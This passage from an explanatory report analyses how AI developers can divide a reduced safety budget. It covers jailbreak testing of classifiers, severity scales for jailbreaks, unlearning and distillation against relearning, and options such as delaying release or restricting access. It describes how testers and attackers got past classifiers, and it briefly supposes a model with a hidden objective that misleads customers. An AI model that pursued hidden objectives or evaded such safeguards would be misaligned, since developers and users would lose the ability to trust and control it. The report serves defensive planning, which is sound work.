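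Using less compute therefore doesn't always mean less safety, but the reduction here came from research and newer underlying models. A developer that ran its old classifiers on only 4% of traffic would get nothing like this result. The systems also protected different Claude models, and the questions and rewards for testers changed, so the four rows can't be read as a single curve of safety against effort.

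Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system. The one serious jailbreak took 30 hours to find, and nobody found one that answered all eight questions at half the detail of an unprotected model. The earlier rule for searches that find nothing implies that finding such a jailbreak would take testers like these at least 580 hours on average. Other attackers may be much faster. The paid testers had found no such jailbreak for the two-classifier cascade either, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. The classifiers made attacks harder but still possible, so the earlier questions about who would put in the effort and who would share the results still apply.

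Cunningham and colleagues also measured how much the safeguards' failures overlap, using about 7,000 exchanges from human attacks. Combining the probe with a classifier lowered the attack success rate well below that of either one alone, while combining two classifiers helped only modestly. The probe and the classifier agreed less about which exchanges looked dangerous than the two classifiers did. The researchers chose the best weighting for each pair using the test data, which slightly overstates how well the combinations perform. Still, adding a different kind of safeguard seems to give more protection than adding another of the same kind, even when both learn from similar examples.

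Developers can also adjust how cautious a classifier is. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic widened what it calls the safety margin, so its cybersecurity classifiers let fewer dangerous requests through but block more harmless ones. A developer that loses some of its testers could widen the margin to compensate, but more of its users' harmless requests would be refused. Widening the margin also won't stop an attack that the classifier rates as completely harmless.

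### How much harm one jailbreak does

Counting jailbreaks gives each one equal weight, although one may expose a minor trick and another a whole field of dangerous knowledge. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a system for rating their severity. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* that it rates jailbreaks by what they let an attacker do, how widely they work and how easy they are to deploy. Ferreira compares it to CVSS, the standard scale for rating software flaws.

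Anthropic had already published a draft scale for cyberattacks with similar criteria, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity. It scores a jailbreak on four points.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker could get the same from existing tools | The output matches an expert's or greatly speeds one up |
| Breadth | It works on a single software flaw | It works on many kinds of target and task |
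| Ease of weaponisation | The attacker needs skill and effort to use it | The model does most of the work |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

The sum of the scores gives a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is several times as serious as the one below. A high score on one criterion can partly make up for a low one on another, but if the capability gain is zero, the level is zero whatever the other scores are.

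Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw. The harm from a weak safeguard therefore depends partly on what attackers can already do without the model, and it can shrink even if the developer does nothing.

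The breadth of a jailbreak, meaning the share of requests it works on, matters most when an attack has several steps. Suppose an attacker needs help with five steps, and the jailbreak succeeds or fails on each one independently. A jailbreak that works on 80% of requests gives the attacker a 33% chance of getting help with all five, while one that works on 40% gives a 1% chance. Because a single refusal can stop the attack, a safeguard that makes jailbreaks narrower can prevent most complete attacks while still failing on many single requests. The advantage is smaller if the attacker can try each step repeatedly or get the missing help elsewhere.

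Severity levels also let a developer choose a worst-case goal that takes less effort to meet. In the earlier example with 1,000 independent routes, halving the effort left a 0.004% chance that every route was closed. But if only 50 of those routes could lead to a jailbreak at level 3 or above, halving the effort lowers the chance that all 50 are closed from 99.5% to about 61%.

This approach depends on accurate grading. Under Anthropic's draft, a developer can raise a level above the calculated score but can't lower it. It might raise the level because the jailbreak creates a greater risk when combined with other known ones, or because even a narrow jailbreak has exposed a new critical flaw in widely used software. But somebody still has to choose the four scores. Gleave writes that developers contest the severity of jailbreaks that outsiders report, and a developer with too few staff to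 fix everything has a reason to score them low.

### Paying for resistance to relearning

Severity depends on what a model knows, so some developers try to remove dangerous knowledge altogether. *Unlearning* is training that aims to do this after the model has learned the material. However, the knowledge often remains in hidden form, and an attacker who has the weights can bring it back with a little more training.

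In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a model to imitate another that had never seen the unwanted material. The model's behaviour changed, but even after this idealised unlearning it could quickly relearn the material. However, when they trained a new model from random weights on the outputs of an unlearned one, a process called *distillation*, the new model picked up the wanted behaviour without the hidden knowledge.

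Training a new model from nothing is expensive, so the researchers also developed a cheaper version, which they call UNDO. It damages the unlearned model by mixing random noise into its weights, then trains the damaged copy to match the undamaged one's outputs. In simplified form,

starting weights = (1 − *α*) × unlearned weights + *α* × noise

The copy is unchanged when *α* is zero and starts from scratch when *α* is one. More noise destroys more of the hidden knowledge, but repairing the model's useful abilities then takes more compute. The developer can therefore choose how much resistance to add.

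UNDO is one of the clearest cases of a safety method whose protection falls gradually as a developer spends less. At its strongest setting, it resisted relearning as well as a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, while using 60–80% of the compute and needing labels for only 0.01% of the original training data. If retraining would cost $10 million, this setting would cost $6–8 million, and a developer with $4 million could still get some extra resistance by adding less noise.

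The curve is smooth partly because it measures how much retraining an attacker needs. Someone with the data and enough compute can teach the dangerous material even to a model that never saw it, so no setting makes the knowledge impossible to restore. The researchers measured the detailed trade-off on synthetic language and arithmetic tasks. The method also helped on a more realistic test of hazardous knowledge, but a developer would have to measure the curve again for a large commercial model.

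### Checks to make before a cut

These cases suggest a set of checks that someone can make for a particular safeguard before reducing the effort spent on it.

| Check | Favours a gradual fall | Favours a threshold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Give a finished jailbreak to a novice | They still need much time or skill | They can use it at once |
| Estimate what different attackers can spend | Their budgets vary widely | Most have similar budgets, close to the current price |
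| Count how often all layers fail together | About as often as independent layers would | Much more often |
| Grade the jailbreaks that testers find | Most are narrow and add little to existing tools | One is enough for severe harm |
| Time the repair of a known route | Days, on a hosted model | Never, on downloaded copies |
| List what the cut removes | A little work on every known route | All the work on one route |

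Some of these answers can override the others. Independent filters that run in separate software add little protection to a downloadable model, because users can run the model without them. A wide range of attackers' budgets doesn't help once a jailbreak is free, because every attacker can afford it. Severe harm alone doesn't make protection fall abruptly, so the developer still has to estimate how quickly it falls.

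Suppose a company hosts a model behind two different kinds of filter and halves the staff who repair known jailbreaks. If its jailbreaks are mostly narrow and repairs take two weeks instead of one, protection will probably decline gradually, with each jailbreak useful for about twice as long. If the company instead saves money by dropping its only filter for biological misuse, attackers need just one route, and the remaining filter's good record in other domains won't protect against them.

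## Dividing a reduced safety budget

A developer whose safety budget is cut can narrow what the model does, delay its release, let fewer people use it, rely on repairing failures quickly, or do a little less of all its safety work. If the goal is to leave no attack route open, the last option can provide almost no protection, though it is tempting because nobody has to set priorities.

### Narrowing the scope

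Suppose the 1,000 routes in the earlier coverage model fall into ten domains of 100 routes each, such as biological misuse, cyberattacks and fraud. The full budget allows 9.2*k* of effort on each route, but the developer has only half that budget. If the developer spreads the effort evenly, each route gets 4.6*k* and has a 99% chance of being closed. Each domain then has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, chance of being fully closed, so the developer can expect to close 3.7 domains. If the developer works on only five domains, each route in them gets the full 9.2*k*. Each of those domains then has a 99% chance of being fully closed, so the developer can expect to close 4.95.

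| Domains worked on | Chance that each is closed | Expected number closed | Chance that all of them are closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99% | 4.95 | 95% |
| 6 | 95% | 5.7 | 76% |
| 7 | 87% | 6.1 | 38% |
| 8 | 73% | 5.8 | 8% |
| 10 | 37% | 3.7 | 0.004% |

A developer that wanted to close as many domains as possible would work on seven, but one that promised its customers that every domain it worked on was closed would do much better with five.

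Working on five domains protects all ten only if the developer withholds the model's abilities in the other five. It could leave the relevant material out of the training data, or block whole topics with a crude filter that doesn't distinguish vaccine researchers from attackers. Both methods use some of the budget, and either may fail. When Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model still solved 81% of the company's exploitation tasks. If withholding five domains takes a tenth of the full budget, the other five get 7.4*k* per route, and the chance of closing all of their routes drops from 95% to 73%. The 73% figure assumes that the withholding works.

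Withholding domains also blocks legitimate requests. If each domain accounts for 1% of those requests, withholding five domains blocks 5% of them, about 100 times the share of ordinary traffic that Anthropic's newest published classifiers refused. People who defend against the same threats, such as security engineers and public health researchers, may lose the most. Some of them will move to a rival's model, which may have weaker safeguards.

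A developer that neglects five domains but leaves the model's abilities there available is betting on which domains attackers will target. If each attacker wants one particular domain and won't switch, concentrating the budget on the other five domains beats an even split as long as those five cover more than 37% of the attackers' aims. But attackers who can switch will look for the neglected domains and may find them quickly. Grok 4.5's uneven results across domains show how easily testing can reveal such a gap.

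A wrong guess also matters more in some domains than in others. If the developer protects five domains where misuse is common but does little harm, and neglects one where a single success could kill thousands of people, the risk will remain severe even though five domains are closed. The developer should therefore prioritize domains first by the worst harm that one failure could do, and then by how often people attempt it.

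### Leaving unfinished domains switched off

The computer security principle of *fail-safe defaults* is that a system should grant access only where someone has given permission, instead of granting everything that nobody has forbidden. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) described the principle in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* and credited it to E. Glaser, who proposed it in 1965.

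"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" argues that an error in a list of permissions tends to shut out someone who should have access, which people notice quickly. An error in a list of prohibitions tends to let in someone who shouldn't have it, and this may go unnoticed in normal use.

Under this rule, a developer would switch on each of the ten domains only after it passed its tests. A budget cut would leave more domains switched off, and customers would complain. If the developer instead kept a list of forbidden topics, the same cut would leave dangerous topics off the list. Those topics would work normally, so nobody would complain. Fail-safe defaults thus turn a loss of safety into a loss of usefulness, which is much easier to notice.

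Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended keeping designs small and simple, because flaws that open an unwanted path don't show up in ordinary use, so someone has to find them by careful inspection. *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* similarly says OpenBSD has few features because its developers couldn't apply their security review process to as much code as Ubuntu contains.

Massacci points out in *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security* that the rule assumes people use the system to get information, so a refusal leaves them no worse off. This assumption can fail when software controls physical things. In the Finnish city of Lappeenranta, an attack cut off a heating system's internet connection. The system kept rebooting to restore the connection and eventually shut down the heating. In March 2019, the pilots of an Ethiopian Airlines plane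 tried to override its faulty anti-stall software, which blocked them and put the plane into a fatal dive.

A model can safely refuse questions about toxins, but an AI agent halfway through moving a hospital's patient records could do harm by stopping. The developer therefore has to choose the safe default for each function. The safe default is usually to allow handing control back to a person.

### Delaying the release

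A developer that has lost staff can delay the release instead of giving up any domain. Suppose the original plan was 12 weeks of work on all ten domains, and the safety team has shrunk by half. If the developer releases the model on schedule, it has a 0.004% chance of having closed every route. Six extra weeks bring the total effort to 75% of the plan and the chance to 36%, and 12 extra weeks restore the original 90% chance. The only drawback is that users get the model later.

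Waiting doesn't help if the team lacks money for compute. It can also do little if other teams use the extra weeks to add features, since each new feature may open more routes.

Anthropic's recent decisions are an example of delay, although the company was adding to its safety work rather than cutting it. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay describing two measures. The first postponed pretraining of the next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the main purpose was to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. The second paused the general release of new frontier models until the company had improved the classifiers that detect misuse. Amodei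 wrote that these were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). That article describes the six weeks as a delay to the release, but in the essay they apply to pretraining.

The pause on releases lasts until the classifiers are good enough, and Amodei said the pretraining delay could also grow if progress was unsatisfactory by January. Conditions like these protect better than a fixed date, because a team that falls behind can't just wait for the date to pass. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others.

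The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, used a model to estimate that the pretraining delay would postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) considers this estimate slightly too low. Anthropic's research continues during the six weeks, so most of the progress towards later models continues too.

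Anthropic also plans to try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to help develop future ones. Lifland estimates that keeping to this wait throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei suggests a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would delay the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five. These figures are all medians of very wide ranges.

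The estimate of two to three days measures only how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive, not how much safer the next model would be. Six weeks of work could make the weights considerably harder to steal even if the capabilities arrived almost on schedule. Judging the delay as a safety measure would require knowing what the teams finished in those six weeks.

Delay also has a commercial cost. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares still rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, so investors evidently didn't see it as a disaster, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

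A company can't hold back its competitors by delaying. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) supports slowing down but considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, and therefore probably an international agreement.

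### Restricting access

If the developer can't close every route, it can reduce the number of people looking for the open ones. In the earlier example with ten open routes, the chance that 100 attackers would all find nothing was 0.2%. If checks on customers reduce the number of attackers to ten, that chance rises to 38%. The developer also knows who its customers are, so it can investigate suspicious use and ban people.

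Both governments and companies have restricted access to strong models. According to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, an advocacy group's account of American policy, the Trump administration effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models in June 2026 and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. Anthropic has also limited its own employees' use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

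Vetting can miss attackers, however, who may steal a customer's account or already work for a customer. A single customer who publishes a jailbreak can also undo much of the benefit once the developer opens access more widely. Checks based on a company's size or reputation favour large, established organisations over independent researchers, students and small firms, some of whom would have found and reported flaws.

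Restricting access protects much less against hidden objectives. A model that secretly favours one supplier will mislead a carefully vetted hospital as readily as any other. Limiting internal use, as Anthropic did, is more relevant, because a model with a hidden objective could do damage inside the company long before its release.

### Waiting and then repairing

Repairing routes after release can look much more efficient than closing them beforehand. With half the budget, the developer leaves about ten routes open but doesn't know which, so closing them before release means doubling the work on all 1,000. If attackers reveal them, the developer can spend another 9.2*k* on each of those ten, which uses 1% of the full budget. After spending 51% in total, the developer is about as well protected as it would have been with the full budget, but only after about ten successful attacks.

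Böhme and Moore (2010) studied this trade-off in a model they call the *iterated weakest link*. A defender protects an asset against 25 possible threats and knows what each defence costs, but is unsure how much each attack would cost the attacker. In every round, the defender chooses which defences to have in place, and the attacker uses the cheapest attack still available if it is profitable. The defender learns from each attack where the weakest link is.

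The table compares a defender who must choose all defences at the start with one who can add more later. The uncertainty level measures how far an attack's true cost may be from what the defender expects.

| Uncertainty | Defences, one chance only | Rounds with an attack | Initial defences, repair allowed | Rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
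| 4 | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

With no uncertainty about which links are weak, waiting has no advantage. With a little uncertainty, a defender who can repair starts with nine defences instead of 12 and suffers more attacks, but the return on security spending rises from 31.2% to 52.8%. At high uncertainty, a defender with only one chance gives up on defence altogether, since most of the money would go to the wrong defences. Being able to repair makes some early protection worthwhile again. Leaving some known threats undefended for a while can therefore be rational.

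This result depends on how much damage each attack does. Here the asset is worth $1 million and each attack costs the defender $25,000, so the defender can absorb several attacks and learn from them. If one attack could destroy the asset, the defender would learn of the weakness too late to protect it. Böhme and Moore also count only the defender's own losses. They accept that the public may need protection from a company whose cheapest policy leaves other people exposed. This is usually the situation when someone misuses a model against a third party.

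Attackers also switch to other weaknesses after one is fixed. When British banks introduced PINs for card payments, fraud in shops fell, but criminals moved to foreign cash machines and to purchases that don't require presenting the card. The banks hadn't expected this to happen so quickly.

Work before release can reduce the need for later repair. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends the iterated weakest link model to secure software engineering, which makes the defender less uncertain about its vulnerabilities and makes attacks more expensive. Similarly, a developer that cuts some safety training but keeps its testers would at least know better where to use the remaining training.

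*Rapid Response* (2024), by Peng and colleagues, was an early demonstration of fast repair for jailbreaks. They took as little as one example of each type of jailbreak, had an AI model generate many similar ones, and trained a filter on the results. The best version reduced the success rate of further jailbreaks of the same types by a factor of more than 240, and that of variants less similar to the examples by a factor of more than 15.

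The smaller factor may better predict what happens after a repair. Timm and colleagues adapted public jailbreaks for their attacks instead of copying them, because developers tend to block the exact versions that circulate widely, while the underlying mechanism still works in a new form. A repair that covers only the published version may therefore fix very little of the vulnerability.

Some failures can't be repaired. A developer can't fix weights that others have already downloaded, and closing the route to a death or an epidemic doesn't undo it, however quickly the developer acts. The developer also can't fix a jailbreak that an attacker keeps secret or a hidden objective that nobody has noticed.

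In Yudkowsky's dialogue, fixing bugs as they appear is acceptable for software that handles no money or valuable data, has no internet connection and can't injure anyone. Few leading AI models fit that description, but some of their domains come closer to it than others. For example, developers can delay fixing a jailbreak that produces rude poems.

### Spreading the work thinner

An even cut is sometimes right. Varian shows that when protection equals the effort on the weakest link, a planner should put equal effort into every link. For two links, the best common level *x* satisfies

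(*v*₁ + *v*₂) × *P*′(*x*) = *c*₁ + *c*₂

where *v*₁ and *v*₂ are what a working system is worth to the two people responsible for the links, *c*₁ and *c*₂ are their costs per unit of effort, and *P*′(*x*) is how much one more unit on both links raises the chance that the system works. The right side adds the two costs because someone has to raise both links at once. This makes protection more expensive than under the total-effort rule, where the person with the lower cost can do all the work.

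Equal effort here means protecting each area equally well, not spending the same amount on each. If a unit of protection costs twice as much in chemistry as in fraud, chemistry needs twice the money.

Varian's result is consistent with concentrating on five domains. If all ten domains have to stay available, an even split gives the best chance of closing every route in the coverage model, but with half the budget that chance is 0.004%. A developer that can withhold some domains should do that first, then divide its effort evenly among the routes that remain.

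Spreading the work is also sensible where protection falls slowly as effort is cut. In the earlier example with ten families of attacks, halving the training compute for all of them did far less harm than dropping five. Where protection falls steeply, it is better to finish fewer domains and withhold the others.

A developer that doesn't know *k* can't be sure which kind of curve it faces. If routes are half as hard to close as it thought, spreading half the budget evenly has a 90% chance of closing all ten domains, and withholding five of them would be unnecessary. If routes are twice as hard, an even split almost certainly closes none, and even the five-domain plan has less than a 1% chance of closing all five. Testing one domain at two or three levels of effort before dividing the budget could prevent either mistake.

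In a model of attackers and defenders, *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) finds that a small change in a system's initial vulnerability can make the defender's best investment jump. Cutting every budget line by the same percentage is therefore a poor rule unless someone has checked that each line can bear the cut.

### A floor for every domain

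However a developer divides its budget, some protections are so well known that it has little excuse for lacking them. FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards in July 2026 to define this minimum. The standard requires developers to use reasonable, up-to-date safeguards so that no known or easily found version of the jailbreaks it lists reliably gets dangerous help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It requires only defences that other developers already use in their products. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not meet the standard in the July tests.

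Passing the standard doesn't guarantee that a model is secure, but Timm and colleagues argue that a model that fails it lacks state-of-the-art protection and that better engineering could have prevented the failure. A developer left with half its budget can therefore use the standard to decide what it must not cut, but not to show that its other cuts are safe.

A floor is particularly useful when different companies control different links, since none of them gains by doing more than the least careful one. Varian shows that making a company pay for the damage it causes others isn't generally enough to fix this. A better rule sets a level of due care and makes a company liable only if it falls below that level, which gives every company a reason to reach it. The Minimal Standard has no legal force, but *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require it when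 they buy AI systems and use it to decide where to spend limited testing budgets.

Testing attacks in stages can save money without losing much. Timm and colleagues first tried each of their 1,500 attacks on eight requests per domain. An attack went on to 24 new requests only if it worked on at least half of the eight, and to the full set of 72 only if it worked on at least half of the 24. The first stage used a ninth of the requests needed to test every attack in full. An attack that succeeds on 75% of requests, as scored by the automated judges, has only about a 3% chance of being missed in the first stage. The judges' own errors were a bigger problem, since they missed about 24% of the real jailbreaks in a sample checked by people.

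Developers have less guidance above the floor. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* states that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work, or how much stronger they should become as models improve. For now, each developer has to set its own target and state it.

### When to withdraw the claim

Before anyone proposes a cut, the developer should set the minimum effort that each safety claim requires. Suppose the developer claims at least a 90% chance that all five of its remaining domains are closed. In the coverage model, this takes about 8.5*k* on each of the 500 routes, or 46% of the original budget. The developer can make the claim with 50% of that budget. If another cut leaves it with 40%, it must either withdraw the claim or stop work on one more domain and withhold it, since the other four need only 36%.

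The margin between 46% and 50% is small. If *k* is 10% higher than the developer believes, the claim needs 51% of the original budget, so half is not enough. A developer with only a rough estimate of *k* should therefore set the minimum well above the calculated figure.

Before accepting a smaller budget, the person responsible can work through these steps:

1. Write down what must hold, in which domains, and with what probability.
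2. Rank the domains by the worst harm that one failure could do. Don't rely on repair where the harm is irreversible or people can download the weights.
3. Work out how many domains the remaining budget can protect to the stated level, and withhold the others until they pass their tests.
4. Attack the withheld domains too, to check that the abilities really are unavailable.
5. If the model would be too limited to be useful, delay the release or restrict access, and state what must be true before either measure ends.
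6. Reserve staff and money for repairs, with a deadline for each one.
7. Test every available domain against the Minimal Standard or something stricter.
8. Record the level of effort below which the developer will withdraw the safety claim, and name the person who will withdraw it.
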